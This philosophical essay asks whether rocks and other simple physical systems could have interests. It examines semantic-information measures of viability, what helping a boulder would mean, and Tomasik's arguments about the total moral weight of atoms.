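A hurricane depends on its surroundings even more, since it dies out over cold water. Warm water is something like a resource for it, as wax is for a candle flame. The hurricane still scores low because, at least over an hour, it does not need information about where the warm water is. The value of information therefore measures whether a system survives by being in the right state for the surroundings it happens to be in, which is a narrower question than whether it needs anything from its environment.

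A system may also score low only because its environment makes survival easy. In the simulation by Sowinski and colleagues, a forager that moves fast enough through a rich enough field becomes practically immortal even if its sensor is useless, because it keeps running into food by accident. The sensor then does nothing for its survival, although the forager works exactly like one that would starve without its sensor. Similarly, a mouse in a cage with food in every corner gains nothing from knowing where the food is, but tormenting it is just as bad for it. This is a problem for using the score to decide what deserves moral concern.

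A defender of rocks might use this to argue that a rock doesn't need information because hardly anything in a field can destroy it, and that being hard to destroy shouldn't make a thing matter less. That is fair, but the mouse will start to use what it knows if we take away its easy supply of food, while the rock won't respond even if we put it in a stream that is wearing it away.

### Salt in the desert

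Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the results depend on how a scientist divides the world into a system and its environment, what period she considers, and which systems and surroundings she starts with. These choices can change the result completely.

The bird's memory of its food makes no difference to its survival over one second, because no bird starves that quickly, or over a century, because the bird will be dead by then either way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest studying human beings over a period between about 100 milliseconds, our fastest reaction time, and about 100 years. This is sensible advice for a biologist who already knows what she is looking for, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a rock has interests, since nobody knows what the right period for a rock would be.

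The choice of starting conditions can even give rocks a high score. In another invented example, half of our rocks are lumps of salt in a desert and the other half are lumps of granite in a rainy valley. All of them stay whole for a year. If we shuffle the rocks between the two places, half of the salt ends up in the rain and dissolves. With 1,024 ways of being dissolved, the entropy rises from 1 bit to 4 bits. The correlation between the kind of rock and the climate is therefore worth 3 bits of viability, almost as much as the bird's memory. Yet the salt isn't doing anything to survive, and we find it in deserts because the salt elsewhere has washed away.

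Kolchinsky and Wolpert can deal with the salt by using a second measure, *observed* semantic information, which leaves out what a system has stored at the start and counts only what it newly takes in from its surroundings as time passes. The forager's sensor provides this kind of information. The salt takes in nothing new, so it scores zero. Once we know that a rock is salt, we already know that it is in the desert, so we learn nothing more about what will happen to it by examining its surroundings. This makes observed information the better of the two measures for distinguishing living things from rocks.

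To make the scientist's choices less arbitrary, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest picking whichever system, period and starting conditions give the highest score. They hope this could eventually identify agents automatically. But if we use the score for stored information and pick the starting conditions that give rocks the highest score, we will get arrangements like the salt in the desert, and rocks will look more like birds.

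Herrmann-Pillath (2021), in *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information*, objects that an outside observer also decides how to scramble the information. An animal has to sort its surroundings into categories for itself, as a rabbit does when it picks out the sound of a snake from other noises in the grass. He thinks only trial and error can explain how it came to do this, either in the animal's own behaviour or over generations of natural selection. This would exclude the salt, since lumps of salt don't try anything out or pass anything on to later lumps. But it also brings back the evolutionary history that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to do without, and with it the difficulty that the first cell on Earth had no ancestors.

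### Choosing what counts as survival

The scientist must also decide what viability means, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert say. Sowinski and colleagues instead describe the forager's viability as "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert seem to be right, because Sowinski and colleagues wrote the rule that the forager dies when its tank is empty. They could have counted it as existing for as long as it had a position in the field.

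Entropy is a less obvious measure of viability than a forager's lifetime, and it gives some strange results. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a rhinoceros and a human being both have low entropy, so by this measure one could turn into the other without losing viability. A dead system can also have low entropy. In the invented example, if there were only one way of being dead, a bird that was certain to die would have an entropy of zero, the same as a bird that was certain to live. If there were about a million ways of being dead instead of 1,024, the bird's memory would be worth about 8.5 bits instead of 4.5, although the memory would save no more birds.

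One could avoid this by defining viability as the probability of being alive. The memory would then be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, however many ways there were of being dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider this definition but note that it would require specifying which states count as being alive, which is extremely hard even for a bacterium. For a rock, it is partly a matter of convention. Whether a boulder still exists after splitting in two depends on whether we are interested in that particular boulder or only in the granite.

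Later researchers have chosen measures of viability to suit their purposes. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests that an organism's viability could track a resource such as carbon or phosphorus. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) extends the definition of semantic information to information that a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* discusses artificial cells that are not yet alive, so it proposes measuring how well they perform a task set in advance, such as detecting certain chemicals and releasing a toxin that kills cancer cells in response.

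These are reasonable things to measure when designing a medical treatment. But killing cancer cells is the goal of the doctors and their patients, just as the engine's purpose comes from its driver. If engineers can define viability as any goal they choose, a high score is no longer evidence that the information means something to the system itself.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that viability differs from an arbitrary goal because it applies to every physical thing, and because a system nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. A trader, for example, has to be alive to make money. This shows that survival is useful to a system that already has other goals, but not that survival is a goal for a system that has no others, such as a rock.

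### Whether a high score means that survival is good

Kolchinsky and Wolpert think that a high level of semantic information is necessary for being alive but perhaps not sufficient. They accept that some robots may count as autonomous agents too. A robot vacuum cleaner that stores the location of the stairs could have a high level of semantic information, since without it the robot may fall and smash. Storing the location of its charger would matter much less on their definition, because a robot with a flat battery is still in one piece. Few people think that the vacuum cleaner itself loses anything when it breaks.

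There may be even simpler cases. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of research on information in living systems, suggests testing the theory on tiny non-biological particles that can acquire and process information. If these particles used information to last longer, a biocentrist could no longer use the score to separate living things from everything else. She would have to include the particles or find another criterion.

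Information can shorten a system's existence without being wrong. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory gives such information a negative value, and they count this as an advantage because they think it captures what it is for a system to be mistaken about the world. But the agent in their simulation that moves away from its food has exact information about where the food is, and a salmon that swims home to spawn dies because it has found the right river.

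The salmon example also suggests that survival is too narrow a test of what matters to a system. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett 2024) gives the related example of the Buddha, whose teachings changed the world but probably did little to prolong his life or continue his family line. Bartlett proposes replacing viability with a measure of how much the future of the whole surrounding system would change if we scrambled the information. He divides this change by the number of bits scrambled, so a small amount of information with large effects scores high.

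This is a good way to measure influence, but it makes the theory less relevant to moral concern. One of Bartlett's examples is an ancient Egyptian text with a formula for eternal life. If somebody carved it on a stone, scrambling the inscription would change the future of humanity, so the stone would have an enormous score, but the inscription would matter only to people. Survival may be a poor substitute for what matters to a system, but it at least concerns what happens to that system.

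Naidoo (2023), in *What does it mean to be an agent?*, recommends semantic information for grading AI systems by their degree of agency, partly because it avoids unresolved questions about consciousness. The article also reports the philosopher Mark Bedau's objection to explaining anything in nature by its goals. Bedau argues that a system *ought* to take the means to an end only if the end is itself good, but natural facts do not include values.

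Naidoo hopes to overcome this difficulty, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert's calculation does not do so. It uses only probabilities to measure how much more likely the bird is to survive because it remembers where its food is. The result would still be 4.5 bits if the bird were in pain every day of its life. Concluding that the memory is good for the bird requires a further assumption, just as it does for the sugar that keeps a bacterium alive.

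## What would count as helping or harming a rock

Even if things can go better or worse for a rock, it is not obvious what anyone should do about it. In *The Rights of Nature*, Frankel asks what social planning would be like if we set out to look after nature's rights systematically. We can ask the same about a granite boulder halfway up a hillside. Its owner wants to do right by it, and she can leave it where it is, move it into a dry museum case at the same height, or crush it and leave the gravel on the hillside.

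Anyone trying to help a boulder first needs to know what is good for it. One candidate is staying in one piece. Another is moving to lower energy, as objects tend to do when nothing stops them. In his main essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik writes of a ball that "wants" to roll down a hill and a protein that "chooses" the shape with the least free energy. A third candidate is reaching chemical equilibrium with the surroundings, when the boulder's minerals have no further tendency to react. Granite forms deep underground, where it is hot, and at the surface its feldspar slowly reacts with water and turns to clay.

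| What is good for the boulder | Leaving it on the hillside | Putting it in a museum case | Crushing it to gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in one piece | Bad in the long run, because frost and rain break it up | Best | Worst |
| Moving to lower energy | Good in the long run, because the boulder or its fragments end up further downhill | Makes almost no difference | Slightly bad at first, because new surfaces take energy to make, but good later, because rain moves gravel more easily than boulders |
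| Reaching chemical equilibrium | Good, but very slow | Worst, because the reactions need water | Best, because water reaches more of the rock |

If the standard is staying in one piece, the museum is best and crushing is worst. If the standard is chemical equilibrium, the order is reversed. If the standard is energy, whether crushing helps or harms the boulder depends on how long the owner waits before judging. Physics and chemistry tend to weather a boulder on a hillside until no boulder is left, so the owner cannot both preserve it and let it follow its tendencies.

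Tomasik's essay suggests other candidates, which add to the difficulty. Any net force on a thing might mean that it is dissatisfied with its present state. No net force acts on a boulder at rest on a hill, a boulder at rest in a case, or a heap of gravel, so the owner could choose any of these. Or perhaps matter prefers to "calm down" to a lower temperature, in which case she should cool the boulder.

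*If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* (Roelofs and Kuske, 2024) quotes the philosopher Simon James, who suggests that judgments about damage to inanimate things reflect human views about how those things ought to be. We usually say that a chip damages a china vase, but from a detached point of view the vase has only changed from one state to another. Crushing a boulder also seems to damage it, so staying in one piece may seem good for the boulder, but a builder who needs gravel will think that crushing improves it.

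People's goods conflict too, and we don't conclude that people have no interests. A job abroad, for example, may be good for a woman's career and bad for her friendships. But we have reason to think that her career and her friendships are both good for her, so the difficulty is how to weigh them. We have no such reason for anything in the table, so the boulder's owner is choosing between guesses about what is good for it.

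Even if she guessed right about what affects the boulder, she might be wrong about whether it helps or harms. A rock that rolls downhill might want to be high. Roelofs and Kuske raise a similar doubt about electrons, which might move apart because being close is painful or because being far apart is pleasant. A particle on which all the forces balance might be content or frustrated, and it would behave the same way in either case. If equilibrium is bad for a boulder, every entry in the bottom row of the table is backwards.

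### A bacterium's candidates mostly agree

We can try the same exercise on a bacterium. Its good might be keeping its membrane whole, taking in food, repairing itself or reproducing. A drop of sugary broth helps with all of these, a drop of clean water helps with few of them, and bleach stops them all. A person who wanted to help the bacterium could choose the broth without first deciding which theory of its good was correct.

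The agreement arises because these activities depend on one another in a self-producing cell. We also have reason to reject equilibrium as a candidate for what benefits a cell, since a living cell constantly works to stay away from chemical equilibrium and is dead once it gets there. A boulder does nothing that gives us a similar reason to reject any of the candidates in its table.

The candidates sometimes conflict. When a bacterium divides, it reproduces, but the original cell arguably ceases to exist. Some bacteria infected by a virus destroy themselves before the virus can multiply, which protects their neighbours. But in most cases we know what would be good for a bacterium, if anything is. Roelofs and Kuske similarly say that there is a fairly clear way to assign interests to living things, since plants, bacteria and animals can all be healthy or diseased, injured or intact.

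This shows that we could act on concern for bacteria, but not that bacteria have interests. Roelofs and Kuske also point out that biological goals and conscious feelings can conflict even in humans. Using contraception, for example, defeats a biological goal but is often wonderful for the person using it.

### The boulder, its grains and its atoms

So far, we have considered only whether the boulder itself gains or loses, but we could ask the same about its mineral grains and atoms. Crushing the boulder leaves most of the grains whole, since each piece of gravel contains many of them, and barely affects the atoms. It also creates thousands of smaller rocks. If each of these is a new moral patient, the owner might even think it generous to crush the boulder.

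A boulder's parts could also fare differently from the whole. A boulder at rest has no net force on it, but its atoms constantly jostle one another. If a net force means dissatisfaction, the boulder is satisfied while its atoms are not. A similar problem may arise for human beings. Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, argues that panpsychism seems to put conscious subjects inside the human organism, and asks how well their lives go.

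Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, looks for a rule for deciding which things to count. He thinks every part of the universe is conscious to some degree, so the problem is as severe as it could be for him. He considers several rules and is not satisfied with any of them.

- We could count only the smallest things, or only the largest. The first ignores whatever experience belongs to the whole, and the second ignores the parts, which do not stop being conscious because they belong to something bigger.
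- We could count every possible collection of parts. A thing with n parts has 2ⁿ collections, counting the empty one, so a pebble with just 100 grains would contain about 10³⁰ candidates. One of them might consist of two grains on opposite sides of the pebble.
- We could count only connected collections. This still leaves a vast number of near-duplicates, such as the boulder together with a little of the air in front of it.
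- We could describe the pattern of activity that makes up each kind of experience, and count the smallest things that fit. Tomasik finds this somewhat promising, but there might be as many patterns as there are collections.

For now he keeps what he calls the "hacky" approach of picking out the most noticeable things at the most noticeable levels. This works tolerably well for people and mice, because a mouse acts as a unit and we can largely ignore rival candidates, such as the mouse plus a thin layer of surrounding air. It works badly for a boulder. Geologists distinguish boulders from grains because the distinction is useful, but that doesn't tell the owner whether to promote the boulder's good or the grains' good when they conflict.

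The essay on Reducing Suffering adds a difficulty from physics. Many physicists think that particles are not the basic constituents of the world. Sean Carroll, for example, argues that the universe consists of fields, which extend through all of space, and that an electron is an excitation in a field, like a wave in an ocean. If so, it is unclear what we would be attributing feelings to. Tomasik thinks that our usual ethics of adding up the experiences of separate individuals may need revision to account for fields. He also warns that later physicists may discard the entities we now think of as real.

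### What Tomasik would do about it

Tomasik nevertheless asks how we might improve matters for simple physical things. He rules out looking after atoms one by one, since whatever looked after an atom would itself have to contain many atoms, and considers large-scale changes instead. Perhaps what happens in the sun is more painful than what happens in asteroids, in which case a very advanced civilization should turn the sun's matter into heavier elements sooner. Perhaps dense stars contain less suffering than diffuse ones. Or perhaps energy is more painful than matter, which would be a reason to slow nuclear fission.

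He offers these as illustrations, and admits that working out which processes involve more suffering seems almost absurd at present. He begins each with "maybe", and the reverse of each would be equally plausible. He thinks most people who came to believe in happiness and suffering in physics would be about as likely to see more happiness there as more suffering. Those who saw more happiness might want to create more physical activity, which would horrify someone who prioritizes reducing suffering. He is therefore unsure whether people who share his concern should promote it.

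### Ten billion people's worth of hydrogen

Tomasik's essay explains why the interests of simple systems such as the boulder, whatever they are, may matter in total even if each system gets very little weight. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms. If each counts for 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person, together they count for 10⁸⁰ × 10⁻⁷⁰ = 10¹⁰ people, or ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

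This compares everything in the universe with everyone on Earth, but an ordinary act affects far fewer atoms. The table shows how many people a one-kilogram rock and the Earth would each be worth at different moral weights, based on rough atom counts.

| Weight of one atom, as a fraction of a person | One-kilogram rock (10²⁵ atoms) | Earth (10⁵⁰ atoms) | Observable universe (10⁸⁰ atoms) |
|---|---|---|---|
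| 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁵ people | 10⁻²⁰ people | 10¹⁰ people |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ people | 10¹⁰ people | 10⁴⁰ people |
| 10⁻²⁵ | 1 person | 10²⁵ people | 10⁵⁵ people |

At Tomasik's weight, all the atoms in the Earth together count for far less than one person, so by his arithmetic the owner has no reason to spare her boulder. The atoms' weight matters only to someone who could affect them on a cosmic scale. But nobody knows how to choose between the weights in the table. At a weight of 10⁻²⁵ per atom, which is also unimaginably small, a rock that fits in one hand would count as much as its owner.

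Tomasik then supposes, generously, that intelligent beings might last for 10²⁰⁰ years. Empty space might go on producing brief fluctuations for roughly 10^(10^(10^56)) years after that, so even with a far smaller weight, physics would eventually outweigh intelligent life. He notes that the physics is uncertain, since Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2014 that such fluctuations do not happen in quiet, empty space.

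One could reply that atoms have exactly zero moral weight. Tomasik's argument that nature contains no sharp cutoff does not rule this out, and there are also reasons to believe it. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out that many experiences seem neutral, and on Singer's view an atom with only neutral experiences would count for nothing. Tomasik answers that this view could be wrong, and that even a tiny chance of error matters when multiplied by the huge number of atoms.

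In that answer, a small weight means a small probability, but the two can differ. According to Convergence Analysis, a person may care less about one being than another because it has less capacity for welfare, because its welfare matters less, or because she is less certain that it matters at all. The third reason raises a problem about averaging called the two-envelopes problem, which Tomasik considers one of the better objections to his argument.

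Suppose someone thinks an atom is equally likely to be worth 10⁻⁷⁰ or 10⁻⁹⁰ of a person. If she measures everything in people, an atom is worth about 5 × 10⁻⁷¹ on average, so the universe's 10⁸⁰ atoms are worth about five billion people. If she measures everything in atoms, a person is worth either 10⁷⁰ or 10⁹⁰ atoms, which averages about 5 × 10⁸⁹, so one person is worth about five billion times as much as all the atoms together. The two calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in the unit. Tomasik has difficulty avoiding this problem because he thinks that whether atoms matter is a question about our values and that no fact determines the right unit.

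Another reply is to add up harms only when they are close enough in size. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) describes this view, which many ethicists find attractive. They would save one person's life before saving any number of people from losing a finger, but they would let one person die to save enough people from losing an arm. Nothing that happens to an atom is anywhere near as bad as a death, so on this view no number of harms to atoms could outweigh one. Our intuitions may be unreliable for numbers like 10⁸⁰, which nobody can picture. The view also allows harms to some atoms to be weighed against harms to others, so it would not help the owner choose between the museum and the hillside if no person or animal had anything at stake.

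Tomasik's solution is to hold several values at once. He compares them to parties in a parliament, an idea he takes from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. When a policy would help one party and hurt another, they bargain, and each gives up what matters less to it to protect what matters most. Concern for physics then cannot override the other values, however large the numbers involved. This is a sensible way to live with an argument that one can neither refute nor fully believe. But the argument does not determine how much influence each value should have, and we would still have to decide what the party for physics should ask for.

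Even if somebody could turn the boulder into a happy human being, the boulder, as a boulder, would care at most negligibly about becoming human, because it cares at most negligibly about anything. Leaving it alone therefore frustrates at most a negligible interest, which almost any interest of a mouse or a person would outweigh. This seems right when we compare one boulder with one mouse. But the universe contains so many simple systems that their negligible interests could together outweigh those of animals and people, unless we also refuse to add them up.

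Someone who believes that particles are conscious may doubt that the particles' interests are small. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, point out that an electron exists for the lifespan of the universe and may have experiences the whole time. Over that time, even very dull experiences could add up to far more welfare than a human life contains.

### Meaningless, indeterminate or useless

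A critic could conclude from the owner's difficulties that her concern for the boulder is meaningless, that it has no definite content, or that it has content she can never use.

Little supports the charge that moral concern for rocks is meaningless. "Keep the boulder in one piece" and "let it weather" are both clear instructions, but there are too many such instructions. The argument from perspective might support the charge if it showed that nothing could be good or bad for a boulder, but that would mean rejecting the supposition that the boulder has interests.

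The table better supports the claim that concern for a boulder has no determinate content. If the boulder has no feelings and does nothing to maintain itself, it is hard to see what fact could make one row right and the others wrong. The puzzle about grains and atoms also supports this claim, since there may be no fact about whose good is at stake. If the claim is right, even someone who knew everything about the boulder could not say whether crushing it was a harm.

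Gottlieb and Fischer reject this conclusion for electrons. They consider a form of panpsychism on which electrons have experiences, and argue that whatever is fundamentally good is good for every being that can fare well or badly. If pleasure is good and pain is bad, this holds for electrons as well as eagles. By the same reasoning, it would hold for a boulder, provided that the boulder as a whole could feel pleasure and pain. The argument does not establish what would be good for a boulder that has interests but no feelings.

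Gottlieb and Fischer accept that concern for electrons would have no practical use. When an electron meets its antiparticle, a positron, the two can annihilate each other and leave two photons. If this is the electron's death, it may deprive the electron of a good future or spare it a bad one, and we have no idea which. If eels avoided other eels and approached something else, we could use their evolution and physiology to infer what they liked and disliked. Electrons repel each other and attract protons, but we have no similar evidence for inferring their likes and dislikes. Plants, if they are conscious, would be easier to help. Zakeri, in *What are the Ethical Implications of Panpsychism?*, agrees that fundamental particles could have significant moral standing without practical consequences.

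Roelofs and Kuske's argument about pleasure and displeasure also supports this conclusion, if we take it to show only that we cannot tell which of the two an electron feels. They also offer another reading, on which behaviour that fits both patterns equally well is some evidence that the electron feels neither. Someone who accepts that reading, and thinks that only pleasure and displeasure create interests, should conclude that the electron has no interests. Those who give the replies about weight grant that atoms have interests but think these should seldom, if ever, change what we do, so their replies don't make concern for atoms meaningless or indeterminate.

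Gottlieb and Fischer consider the objection that if we don't know how to help electrons, perhaps we should try to find out, since there are so many electrons that a discovery about their welfare could be enormously important. They answer that nobody knows how to begin such research, and that the duty to attempt it follows only from a controversial rule about maximizing expected value. Tomasik is more hopeful. In 2006 he wrote that we cannot know whether new asteroids would contain more happiness or more suffering. He now thinks it is too hasty to conclude that the possibilities cancel out, because a little more reflection might reveal an imbalance.

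He is right that ignorance is not evidence of a balance, but more reflection helps only if something could count as an answer. Biologists can find out whether a mouse minds something by seeing what it gives up to avoid it. Unless the boulder's owner already knew what was good for boulders, measuring every crack and speck of new clay would not tell her whether this one was doing well.
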